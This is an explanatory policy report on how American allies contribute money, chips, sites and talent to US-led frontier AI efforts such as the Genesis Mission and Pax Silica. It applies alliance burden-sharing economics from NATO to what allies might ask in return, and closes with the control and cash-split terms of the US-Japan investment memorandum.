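# How allies share costs and control in a US-led frontier AI program

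## What allies contribute and what they ask for in return

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the leading ones. They train them on specialized chips in data centers, and the United States has far more of this computing power than any other country. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations scientific panel that put the American share of capacity in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15 percent. All other countries, including American allies, share the remaining 10 percent or so.

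American AI companies depend on other countries for chips, machinery, money and land. A US-led program is any arrangement, public, private or mixed, in which Americans direct the building of frontier AI and allies contribute to it. A junior partner is an allied state that contributes to such a program.

No fully joint program, with a common budget and a common board, is on the public record as of early December 2026. There is a private industry under American law, and there are two official frameworks that involve allies. The US Department of Energy runs the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science. The State Department runs Pax Silica, a coalition of governments concerned with the supply chains behind AI.

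### What allies bring

The most obvious contribution is capital. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Jeffrey Bean of the think tank ORF America names three foreign investors whose money the State Department hopes to attract: Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and the United Arab Emirates' Mubadala. He also criticizes the lack of firm deals so far. SoftBank is a private company, while Temasek and Mubadala belong to governments, so "allied money" can come from a state or from a firm based there. A government has an obvious claim to something in return only when the money is its own.

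Chips and the machines that make them are harder to replace than money. The Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures most of the advanced AI chips that American companies design, and South Korean firms make most of the fast memory that sits beside them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, treats these machines as a bottleneck in the whole supply chain. It argues that Europe gets less bargaining power from them than it could because it has no cohesive industrial policy for semiconductors.

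Allies also contribute energy and sites for data centers and factories. Some have more power and land to spare than the United States does, or can build faster. The host country faces the political backlash. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a proposed Pax Silica technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

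Allies also contribute talent. Google DeepMind, one of the leading developers, began as a London start-up and still has its headquarters there. *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs — Then Locked Allies Out* (Sofi, 2026) points out that Australia has strong quantum-computing firms, such as Q-CTRL and Diraq, which already combine Australian government funding with US Army research contracts. Britain also contributes safety testing. Its AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests American companies' models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release. Testing costs much less than a data center, and it gives a junior partner direct knowledge of the models that an investor may never get.

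### The scale of the spending

Allied contributions are small compared with what American companies spend. Fortune reported in October 2026, in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Google's parent Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, for a total of up to about $740 billion. Not all of this goes to AI (Amazon also builds warehouses), but data centers account for most of the recent growth.

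Japan pledged in its 2025 trade deal with Washington to invest $550 billion in the United States, one of the largest allied figures. The pledge runs until January 2029 and covers energy, metals and shipbuilding as well as chips and AI. Even if Japan invested the full amount in AI, the yearly total would be around a fifth of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026. The United Arab Emirates promised $1.4 trillion in March 2025, but that is spread over ten years and covers energy and chips as well as AI, so its yearly amount is also at most about a fifth of the companies' planned spending.

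Europe's main plan for AI computing is smaller still. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in November 2026 that seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centers, would cost about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness*. Amazon alone plans to spend several times that in a year. The gigafactories are meant to give Europe its own computing power, not to contribute to an American program, though a good part of the money will probably go to American chips.

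If votes were allocated by financial contribution, most allies would have very few. The case for a larger role has to rest on something else, such as the difficulty of replacing ASML, or on an argument that control should not depend on money.

### Three possible returns

A junior partner could ask for a say in which models the program trains, when it releases them and who may use them. That could mean a vote, a board seat or only a promise that the leader will consult it first. In the summer of 2026, Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked for something at the modest end of this range. He wanted trusted partners "included in the process" of controlling AI technology, so that the rules would not be "something that gets imposed", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

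A safety veto is a partner's right, or physical ability, to stop the training, release or use of an AI system on safety grounds. It is narrower than a vote but stronger, because a partner can use it even when all the others disagree. The right might come from a treaty, and the physical ability might come from holding something the system needs to run. The founding order of the Genesis Mission, the Pax Silica Declaration and the AI statement that followed it include no such right.

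In public, allied governments most often ask for access to models and information. This access comes in several levels. A government may use a model over the internet, on servers the American company controls, where the company or Washington can cut off its access. It may hold the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, in its own data center, where it can keep running the model even after a dispute. Or it may receive only information, such as safety test results and accident reports.

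The European Union has asked to use American models. Axios quoted a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, as looking forward to more talks with Anthropic about Mythos, a powerful model that the company offers only to selected organizations. Regnier said the EU had access to one of OpenAI's cybersecurity models in the meantime. The US Commerce Department had restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models for part of June and kept the power to do so again. The EU had joined Pax Silica, an American AI coalition, only the week before and was still waiting for Mythos, so membership does not guarantee access.

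### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb. It instructs the Secretary of Energy to combine federal supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories into one platform, where researchers can train scientific AI models and have AI agents run experiments. Priority fields include fusion energy, biotechnology and semiconductors.

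The order is much more detailed about companies than about other countries. For outside partners with advanced AI, data or computing, the Secretary must draft standard agreements, settle who owns the resulting inventions, and set rules for vetting users and complying with export controls. In its only sentence on other countries, the order directs the president's science adviser to look for opportunities for "international scientific collaboration" to the extent appropriate.

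The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists the first partners, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI. Sofi describes all 24 as American, which is correct except for Accenture, a consulting firm based in Dublin. None is a foreign government or laboratory.

Sofi complains that this shuts out the very allies who could use the machines. Australia and Britain are working with the United States on quantum technology and autonomous weapons under AUKUS, the three countries' defence pact, and those projects need computing on a scale that few sites outside the Energy Department's laboratories can offer. Sofi proposes offering allied governments the cooperative research and development agreements that American firms already get, under which a federal laboratory and an outside party share staff, equipment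 and results. Models trained on Australian submarine data would stay under Australian control, with technical safeguards against unilateral American access. Sofi concedes that the United States and Australia do not recognise each other's security clearances, and that Australians have reason to doubt they would keep control of their data once it was on American machines.

On 4 June 2026 Japan became the first foreign partner, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026). Each side plans to contribute $500 million over five years, if future budgets allow. Eleven joint teams will draw on twelve American national laboratories and twelve Japanese research institutions, and will have access to the Energy Department's machines and Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. This is the closest thing to a jointly funded US-allied AI program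 now on record. But the announcement describes no joint governing board, and the work is scientific research in quantum information, fusion and particle accelerators.

That also points to a limit in Sofi's argument, because frontier AI is developed outside Genesis. *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) gives a budget that is less than one percent of the four big companies' planned spending for 2026. Outside companies give or lend Genesis the most advanced general models it uses. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to its consortium by October 2026. An ally with full access to Genesis would gain supercomputer time and useful scientific models, but no influence over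 what Anthropic or OpenAI trains next.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica covers far more countries, with smaller commitments to each. It began in Washington on 12 December 2025, when the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Australia and Israel signed a declaration (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, organises it.

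The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and, as Tanner and colleagues note, nonbinding. The signatories encourage partnerships along the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy through chips to "frontier foundation models", and say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of technology behind the AI economy. This is the closest the Declaration comes to promising allies the models themselves, and each government can still decide which partners it trusts and how much effort to make. The Declaration sets up no council, budget or voting rule. Under Secretary Helberg sees this as a merit, calling the initiative "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy" (IANS, *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership*, 2026).

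Membership still grew quickly. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington technology think tank, counts 25 signatories by August 2026. Ten of them, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, joined around a second summit in June. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. Canada and Mexico had not joined, which Bean lists among the criticisms of the scheme.

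Several allies would like to use the partnership to depend less on American AI, while Washington wants them to build on it. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a contribution to the EU's "tech sovereignty", meaning its ability to rely on its own technology. That same week, Helberg called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*.

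At the June summit, 35 signatories, including the United States, also issued a separate *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They support rules that promote innovation and investment. They plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and will explore jointly exporting "our AI stack" to other countries. They want industry to expand access to computing power and to develop trusted models, both open and closed. Neither this statement nor the Declaration contains the word "safety" or gives a government that wants a safety veto any basis for one.

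Public money has been slow to follow. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund, and hoped that private and state investors would add to it. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. The most concrete project is a cargo verification system that starts in Panama, for which the department described a commitment of up to $50 million. The fund is for minerals, factories and chip supply chains, so even if all the money arrives, partners will not be using it to pay for training frontier models or to acquire a stake in them.

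In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, China's proposed international body for AI. Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (17 August 2026) reported that Washington was preparing to tell dozens of countries to choose between the two sides, and to warn them that it would exclude any that also joined the Chinese framework. This condition would weaken junior partners' bargaining position, because they could no longer use the option of working with one side to seek better terms from the other. The United States would not offer them a vote or guaranteed access in exchange.

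The latest step is the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026, signed by the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Its commitments go further than those of the first declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which draws on the State Department's press release, describes a common framework for identifying what the signatories must protect. The framework covers sensitive technology, including software, components and know-how, that would give a hostile power a military or economic advantage, and critical infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications. The signatories undertake to work together to protect both, and call for stronger enforcement of their own national rules.

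They also proposed five working groups on innovation policy, the adoption of "super intelligence" across the economy, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. Judging by their titles, none of the groups will address who decides what the American companies train or release. Bureaucracy Times notes that the declaration does not specify how governments will carry out its commitments. Neither the EU nor any of its member states signed, so the Netherlands, home of ASML, is for now outside the coalition's core group.

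## Why some allies pay less than others: the economics of burden-sharing

Burden-sharing is the way allies divide the costs of a common effort. Most of what economists know about it comes from NATO, because its members report their military spending every year. American officials often accuse the other members of free riding, which means enjoying a common benefit while leaving others to pay for it. Economists use the term without blame and treat free riding as what a sensible government does when it can get protection for nothing. Their models also imply that allies in a US-led AI program could pay much more without increasing total spending.

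### The 1966 model

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) set out to explain why NATO's larger members spent a larger share of their income on defence than its smaller ones. One might have expected the opposite, since the Europeans were much closer to the Soviet army and less able to defend themselves alone.

Olson and Zeckhauser treated deterrence as a public good within an alliance, meaning that no ally can be excluded from it and one ally's use leaves no less for the others. Once NATO could defend Germany and France, they noted, defending Belgium as well cost almost nothing extra. Each government weighs the cost of another unit of defence against its value to itself, taking into account what its allies already provide but ignoring the unit's value to them. In Olson and Zeckhauser's example of two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis has more to protect than Little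 Atlantis, so it buys more defence. By the time it has bought all it wants, there is already more than Little Atlantis would have bought alone, so Little Atlantis buys none.

Suppose, for example, that each of two allies gains a·ln(Q), where Q is their total spending, ln is the natural logarithm and a measures how much the ally values the common good. Returns diminish because one more unit of spending is worth a/Q to an ally, which falls as the total grows. Each ally pays 1 for every unit it adds, so it wants the total to rise until Q equals a, where a/Q has fallen to 1.

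Suppose a is 10 for the large ally and 4 for the small one. Alone, they would spend 10 and 4. If they kept spending those amounts in an alliance, the total would be 14, and one more unit would be worth only 10/14, or 0.71, to the large ally and 4/14, or 0.29, to the small one. Both would therefore want to cut back. The large ally would stop cutting when the total fell to 10, but a unit would then be worth just 0.40 to the small ally, which would keep cutting until it paid nothing. The only stable outcome is that the large ally pays 10 and the small one pays 0.

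Together, the two allies would be better off at 14 units, where the value of another unit to the pair, 14/Q, equals its cost. But neither has a reason of its own to pay for the extra units. In the model, then, contributions are unequal and the allies buy too little of the common good, and the shortage gets worse as the alliance grows. With ten small allies instead of one, the joint optimum would be 50, but the large ally would still pay 10 and the others nothing.

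Real alliances are less extreme, because a country that gets free protection is in effect richer and may spend part of the windfall on defence. Even so, Olson and Zeckhauser found that the large ally still pays more than its proportional share.

Their remedy was for the allies to agree in advance to split the cost of every unit in proportion to what it is worth to each of them, so that the large ally pays 10/14 of each unit and the small one 4/14. Both then want a total of 14, for which the large ally pays 10 and the small one 4. The large ally pays what it paid before and gets 14 instead of 10, a gain of 10·ln(1.4), or 3.36. The small ally now pays 4 for an improvement worth 4·ln(1.4), or 1.35, so it loses 2.65 compared with free riding and will refuse. The large ally could win it over with something that is worth at least 2.65 to the small ally and costs less than 3.36 to provide.

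That gap leaves room for a bargain over control or access. Olson and Zeckhauser note in a footnote that some nations may supply extra forces in return for more influence over alliance policy, and others may give up influence so that their partners pay more. They add that the trade reinforces itself, because an ally that gets the policy it wanted values the alliance more and spends more on it, while an ally that has given up control spends less. By that reasoning, Washington should expect small allied contributions to an AI program that it alone controls.

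Threats do not help the large ally much either. Its best threat is to leave a stingy partner undefended, but it gives that up by signing a treaty. Carrying out the threat would also hurt the large ally, because it values the common defence more than any other ally does and because conquering the partner would strengthen the enemy.

### Joint products, and money that replaces money

The argument so far assumes that an ally gains from its own spending only through its share of the common benefit. Olson and Zeckhauser recognized exceptions such as Portugal, whose forces counted toward NATO's strength while also fighting an independence movement in Angola. The economist Todd Sandler and several co-authors built a general model from such exceptions, treating military spending as a joint product that yields both a common benefit and a private one for the contributor. Richard Cornes and Sandler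 worked out the mathematics in *Easy Riders and Public Goods* (1984). Lecture notes from the University of Warwick give Greece and Turkey as another example, since each armed partly against the other.

Suppose the small ally also gains 3·ln(1+q) from its own spending q. Each additional unit it spends then brings it 4/Q from the common good and 3/(1+q) in private benefit. The large ally still has no private benefit, so it still raises total spending Q to 10 and stops. At that total, the small ally gains 0.40 from the common good per additional unit, so it keeps spending until its private gain per unit falls to 0.60, where the two gains together equal the unit's cost of 1. That happens when 1+q is 5, so the small ally pays 4.

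The large ally now needs to pay only 6, and the small ally, which used to pay nothing, pays 40 percent of the bill. Any finance minister in the large country would call this a success, but the total is still 10.

Allied money has replaced American money in this example because the large ally cares only about total spending. The same could happen in an AI program if Japanese or Emirati investors pay for data centers in the United States that American companies would have built anyway. The companies would borrow less or spend their own money elsewhere. The investors would earn a return, but the models would get no better and no safer.

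A large ally does not always cut its own spending by as much as its partner contributes. It cuts back by less when it also gains privately from that spending, as American AI companies do when they earn revenue from the data centers they own. A company that cannot raise enough capital would also use outside money to add to its own spending instead of replacing it. Some contributions, such as ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, have no American equivalent to replace. An ally that wants its contribution to change the outcome does best to pay for things the large ally would not buy, which might include a good deal of safety research.

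In NATO, the American government wants allied spending to replace its own. The White House's summer fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Defense Investment from NATO Allies* (2026) welcomes higher allied spending as "reducing the burden on the United States" and credits the president with shifting the cost of defending Ukraine to the Europeans. American military spending has fallen from 3.71 percent of GDP in 2014 to about 3.2 percent, according to The National's *Which Nato allies spend the most on defence* (2026), while several European countries have raised theirs.

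But the United States has not cut its spending in absolute terms. *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that US spending rose by nearly $59 billion after inflation between 2022 and 2025, the largest increase of any member. The United States also arms for Asia and the Middle East, so its spending depends only partly on what Europe spends. Replacement is easier to see in particular forces. In June 2026, DPA's *US pressures European NATO allies to shoulder greater share of assets* (2026) described European governments racing to make up for American cuts in the aircraft and ships promised to them in a conflict. In that case the Americans cut first and the allies responded, the reverse of the example above.

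### What an ally can enjoy without paying

How much free riding to expect in an AI program depends on which benefit is at stake, because AI produces several kinds.

Access to a model is close to what economists call a club good, a benefit that members share and can deny to non-members. A company can refuse to open an account, and the US Commerce Department showed in June 2026 that it can restrict access for foreigners generally. A government that contributes nothing can therefore end up without the model, and those that do get it usually pay for what they use, which limits free riding on access. But exclusion also hurts the excluder, which loses customers and may push an ally toward Chinese models, much as Olson and Zeckhauser thought an alliance would hurt itself by driving a member out.

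No country can withhold the benefits of lower catastrophic risk from others. If an American laboratory finds a reliable way to stop AI systems from escaping human control, or decides not to release a model that would help people build a biological weapon, people in Canada and China are safer whether or not their governments paid. Lower catastrophic risk is therefore a pure public good that benefits most of the world, and the model in "An Economic Theory of Alliances" (1966) predicts that countries will severely underpay for it. The leader underpays too, because it spends only as much as its own interests justify.

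In the examples so far, the common good depends on the sum of what everyone spends, but the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that many goods work differently. He imagined a low-lying island where each landowner builds the dike along his own stretch of shore. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so everyone's safety depends on the owner who builds least. Hirshleifer called this a weakest-link good. Its opposite is a best-shot good, where only the largest single effort counts. If several batteries fire at one incoming missile, the city's safety depends on the best battery.

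AI capability is mostly a best-shot good, meaning that the strongest builder sets the frontier. In the example, if the small ally spends 4 on its own project while the large ally spends 10, the best project is still worth 10. The small ally could give the 4 to the leader instead, but the leader might then cut its own spending to 6. To move the frontier, the allies would need a binding promise that their money will add to the leader's spending rather than replace it. Europe's planned AI gigafactories may still be worth building because they give Europe independence, a private benefit in the joint-product model.

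Security of the model weights is a weakest-link good, because a copy stolen from a badly guarded allied data center is as useful to the thief as one stolen from California. If both allies hold the weights and each one's gain depends on the lower of the two security budgets, the small ally will spend no more than 4. The large ally would like a level of 10, but it has no reason to spend more than 4 itself, because thieves would target its partner instead. The best level for the pair is 7 each, since raising both budgets by 1 costs 2 in total and is worth 14/Q to them together, where Q is now the lower budget.

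Here the small ally pays as much as the large one, so it is not free riding, but it cares less about guarding the weights. The large ally would gain by paying for some of its partner's guards, up to a level of 5, though the partner could respond by paying less itself. A simpler option is for the leader to keep the weights, which leaves fewer places to guard. The leader therefore has a good reason to refuse to hand them over, even though holding the weights would protect an ally best in a dispute.

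### The evidence from NATO

Olson and Zeckhauser tested their model on fourteen NATO members, leaving out Iceland. They found that in 1964 countries with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their output on defence. The United States spent 9.0 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. Two poor countries, Portugal and Turkey, were exceptions, at 7.7 and 5.8 percent. The rank correlation between economic size and defence share was 0.490, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. A different set of data for 1960 gave 0.635. Both results were statistically significant.

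Olson and Zeckhauser's second test is more convincing. NATO members paid for shared infrastructure, such as pipelines and supply depots, by negotiated percentages, so every member bore part of the cost of every addition. The model predicts no tendency for large countries to overpay under this rule, and the correlation between size and burden turned negative, at -0.538. Relative to income, Norway's share of the infrastructure bill was seven times the American one. If Americans had paid more elsewhere only because they valued defence more than Europeans did, the pattern would not have reversed with the payment rule. Olson and Zeckhauser acknowledge, however, that the facilities stood in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries, many of them small, so those countries had private reasons to pay.

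The relation between size and spending then weakened. Sandler and John Forbes repeated the calculation in 1980 and found a correlation of 0.319 for 1960 and 0.099 for 1975. (Their figure for 1960 is half of Olson and Zeckhauser's, which shows how unstable a result from fourteen countries can be.) They explained the decline with the joint-product model. In 1967 NATO replaced its threat of massive nuclear retaliation with flexible response, which relied more on conventional forces. Tanks and air defence mainly protect the country that has them, so small allies had more reason to buy their own.

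Plümper and Neumayer argue in *Free-Riding in Alliances* that neither the early correlations nor the later ones can settle the question, because the United States has interests all over the world and would spend a larger share of its income on its military than Denmark even if NATO did not exist. So they looked at growth in spending instead of its level. For twelve allies between 1956 and 1988, they estimated how far each country's military spending rose when American spending rose, and how far it rose when Soviet spending grew faster than American spending. They added the two responses together, so an ally that fully matched either superpower would score 1, and counted any lower score as free riding.

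Eleven of the twelve allies scored below 1. The exception was Portugal, at about 1.1, which for most of the period was a dictatorship fighting colonial wars. West Germany came next, at about 0.6, but its result was uncertain when Plümper and Neumayer varied the statistical model. Britain's score was below zero. Free riding had almost no correlation with the size of an ally's economy (0.10). Excluding Portugal, allies whose capitals were farther from Moscow tended to free ride more, with a rank correlation of 0.61. Plümper and Neumayer concede that, under their method, a country that started with a tiny army and merely kept pace would look like a full contributor.

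Research outside NATO also gives little support to the idea that small size in itself makes a country free ride. PoliSciData's *Free-Riding in Alliances?* summarizes a study of 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 that challenges it. In a laboratory experiment, *Brothers in Arms* (2010), alliance members free rode much less than theory predicted while they faced an outside enemy, though this solidarity could quickly disappear once the enemy was gone. *The likelihood of local allies free-riding*, however, finds that in actual wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan, local partners free rode on about 45 percent of 144 US requests. Free riding is common, but an ally's sense of threat is a better guide to what it will pay than its size.

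Another objection is that some of this was never free riding. Lanoszka argues in *Do Allies Really Free Ride* that if European allies seem to be free riding, it is because they struck a bargain with the United States during the Cold War and agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. That concession doesn't appear in any budget. Countries that agree to American export controls or turn down a Chinese offer could argue that they make a similar unrecorded contribution on AI.

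Allies also cost the leader money, although in the 1966 model an extra member takes almost nothing away from the others. Alley and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Budget Breaker?*, compared the number of American alliance commitments with American defence spending from 1947 to 2019 and estimated that each new commitment adds $11 billion to $21 billion to the defence budget. The cause is uncertain because the dangers that lead a country to take on allies also lead it to arm. If the estimate is roughly right, a leader has reason to ask new members for a contribution when they join. The same could hold for an AI program that has to vet, supply and secure each new partner.

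### The Hague target

At their summit in The Hague in June 2025, NATO's members promised to spend 5 percent of GDP on defence and security by 2035. The target includes 3.5 percent of GDP for armed forces and other core defence, and up to 1.5 percent for related spending such as protecting networks and infrastructure. Spain obtained an exemption. Members will review the plan in 2029.

*Defence Spending* (2026), by the Estonian think tank ICDS, measures progress using NATO's July 2026 estimates. The European members and Canada expect to spend about $634 billion this year, or 2.53 percent of their combined GDP, up from 1.4 percent in 2014. The United States expects to spend $850 billion. The European and Canadian share of NATO's total spending has risen from 30.3 percent in 2021 to 42.7 percent, though it grew only half as fast in the past year as in the year before. Five countries will already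 spend more than 3.5 percent of GDP in 2026: Lithuania and Estonia more than 5 percent, Latvia and Poland between 4.5 and 5 percent, and Greece 3.65 percent. Slovenia, at 1.61 percent, will miss even the old target of 2 percent.

Large countries no longer spend the largest shares of their income on defence. The three Baltic states, among the smallest economies in NATO, spend a larger share than the United States. All three border Russia, as does Poland, which fits Plümper and Neumayer's finding about distance. It also fits the 1966 paper, in which Olson and Zeckhauser expected free riding to fade in times of extreme insecurity and pointed out that Britain kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 even as American forces joined in.

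American pressure probably played a part as well, but it is difficult to separate from the war in Ukraine. CSIS reports that the European members and Canada raised their spending by 33 percent after inflation in the eight years from 2014 to 2022, and by 54 percent in the three years after Russia's full-scale invasion. Doubt about American protection, like a threat, raises spending, because an ally that expects less American help has to buy more itself. The Congressional Research Service's *NATO* (2026) notes that planned American troop cuts have led officials in some European countries to question whether the United States is reliable.

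*The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma*, published in The National Interest, describes a trade-off that faces any leading power. It can press its allies to pay more, but allies with larger forces depend on it less and are harder to steer. An AI program would face the same trade-off. Allies that pay for their own data centers and train their own people reduce what the United States spends, but in time they may no longer need American permission.

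### Who pays for NATO and who decides

NATO members spend almost all their defence money through their national budgets, but they also pay into a common fund for the headquarters, joint operations, air bases and satellite communications. The fund comes to around €5.3 billion in 2026, according to Full Fact's *How much does the US contribute to NATO?*. Each member's share is set by a formula based on national income. The United States and Germany each pay 14.9 percent and Britain pays 10.3 percent, while NATO's *Cost share arrangements* (2024) gives Montenegro a share of 0.0283 percent. The American share is low for a country with about half of the alliance's combined GDP, partly because members agreed in 2019 to reduce it to satisfy American demands for fairer burden-sharing, according to SIPRI's *NATO's direct funding arrangements*.

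Montenegro's say in decisions is formally equal to Germany's. In the words of NATO (2023), "there is no voting at NATO", and members consult until they reach a decision that all of them can accept. The founding treaty does not mention this rule. FOI's *NATO decision-making* (2024), a paper for the Swedish defence research agency, explains that it grew into a custom that now governs strategy, operations and the common funds themselves. (Nuclear weapons are a special case, since only the American president can release American warheads.)

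Consensus requires less of members than unanimity would, because a proposal passes if no government objects, and nobody has to vote in favour. Often this happens through a "silence procedure", in which a proposal is adopted unless someone objects before a deadline. The Congressional Research Service (2003) describes how Greece was widely known to be deeply uncomfortable with going to war against Serbia during the Kosovo conflict. It could have blocked the decision but chose not to, because it knew its allies wanted to act. Small members have an equal right to object, but using it against the countries that protect them is difficult.

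The rule that gives every member the same say also puts little of the largest payers' money at stake. SIPRI puts the common budgets at about 0.3 percent of what members spend on their own forces, and the American contribution is roughly a thousandth of the American defence budget. The United States controls its own troops and Pentagon spending regardless of other members' views. Even so, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said in June 2026 that "annual NATO dues" would depend on other countries meeting their spending targets. If allies pooled the cost of training frontier models, the common budget would hold most of the money, and the largest payer would have much more to lose from the rule.

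## The case for allied money under American control

The largest payer can avoid that risk if its allies supply money and it keeps the decisions to itself. President Trump's administration has made several such deals since 2025, and some analysts outside government defend the principle. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the United States keep control of the world's most capable AI computing infrastructure. Partners would get "subfrontier" computing, which is less than the most advanced models need.

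### Why the leader should decide

The case starts with the large American lead in computing power and spending. If the models disappoint, American AI companies, their shareholders and their lenders take most of the loss. In this view, an allied government that adds a few percent to the total is like any small investor, who would not normally get to run the business.

Divided control would also slow the program. Egan cites research showing that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability about every eight months. If a board of allied governments took eight months to agree on a training run, a rival could by then match the program's previous model with half the computing power originally used. The eight-month delay is a guess, and the board could leave most training decisions to managers.

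Competition with China is the other reason for the United States to keep control. Egan expects the country that supplies most of the world's computing power to have the most influence over the rules for using it, and wants partners to buy from American companies rather than Chinese ones. Export controls alone will not achieve that, because they push allies to look for other suppliers. Egan therefore proposes giving partners technical protections for their data, along with useful AI applications that would make them less eager to have frontier computing of their own.

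Egan would still make Australia and Britain trusted partners near the frontier, partly because American data centers face power shortages and slow permits. The Gulf states would get large data centers, with safeguards to stop them overtaking the United States.

Defenders of this approach add that allies get a good deal because their money brings them a financial return, orders for their companies, lower tariffs and protection. Protection is the vaguest of these benefits. The US-Japan investment agreement covers the other three in some detail but contains no military commitment. A US government editorial, VOA's *Strengthening the US-Japan Alliance*, does present Japanese investment as one of several initiatives to strengthen the alliance and deter its enemies.

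### The US-Japan memorandum

On 4 September 2025 Japan and the United States signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* that sets the terms for the $550 billion Japan had promised in July.

The US president selects each investment from a list recommended by an Investment Committee. The US commerce secretary chairs this committee, which chooses its other members. Before recommending a project, it should consult a Consultation Committee with members from both countries, who can raise strategic and legal concerns. Japan can therefore comment before the decision but has no vote in it. METI's *Consultation Committee on the Japan-U.S. Strategic Investment Initiative* (2026), a notice from Japan's trade ministry, describes a 60-minute online meeting in January 2026 between Japan's trade minister, Ryosei Akazawa, and the US commerce and energy secretaries.

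Once the president has chosen a project, Japan has at least 45 business days, or about nine weeks, to send the money in dollars. The Investment Accelerator, an office of the US Commerce Department, carries out the investment. The United States creates a separate company for each project, called a special purpose vehicle, and manages it as "general partner", the partner who runs a fund while the others only put in money. The memorandum also rules out any fiduciary duty between the two governments, so the Americans who manage Japan's money don't have to put Japan's interests first.

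In return, the United States intends to arrange federal land, water and power for the projects, speed up permits and look for buyers. The committee should also choose Japanese suppliers over comparable foreign ones "where feasible and available". This clause gives Japanese companies no advantage over American ones, so Chou overstates it by calling it a guaranteed preference in *Investing in Security and Success*, an analysis for the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank. Still, the contracts could be large. Toshiba, Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric have expressed interest in supplying equipment for a gas power project, according to METI's *Regarding the First Batch of Projects under the Japan-U.S. Strategic Investment Initiative* (2026). The partners in the F-35 fighter program, who paid part of its development costs, also hoped to win work for their own industries.

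Japan may refuse to fund a project "in its sole discretion", after consulting the United States. If it refuses, it gets a smaller share of the cash, and the president may impose tariffs on Japanese goods at any rate he chooses. As long as Japan has paid for everything it was asked to fund, the United States does not intend to raise tariffs above the level agreed in July 2025.

The memorandum is not legally binding, and either government can end it at any time by written notice. The governments handle disputes through consultation, with no court or arbitrator. The memorandum is subject to each country's laws, and Japanese law lets the state-owned Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC) lend only when it is confident of repayment. Japan therefore has a defensible reason to turn down a bad project, though the memorandum does not exempt it from the penalties for refusing.

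### How the two countries divide the cash

Suppose Japan puts $10 billion into a project that will last at least 20 years, at an interest rate of 5 percent. For the first year, Japan is entitled to $0.5 billion in interest and a twentieth of the principal, another $0.5 billion, for a total of $1 billion. The United States, which has put in no cash, splits the project's cash evenly with Japan until each has $1 billion, then takes 90 percent of the rest. If the project yields $3 billion that year, Japan gets $1.1 billion and the United States gets $1.9 billion, before US taxes on Japan's share.

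A refusal to fund some other project would remove the interest from Japan's entitlement, which would fall to $0.5 billion:

| Cash from the project in year one | Japan / US, normal terms | Japan / US, after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.5 bn / $0.5 bn | $0.5 bn / $0.5 bn |
| $2 billion | $1.0 bn / $1.0 bn | $0.6 bn / $1.4 bn |
| $3 billion | $1.1 bn / $1.9 bn | $0.7 bn / $2.3 bn |

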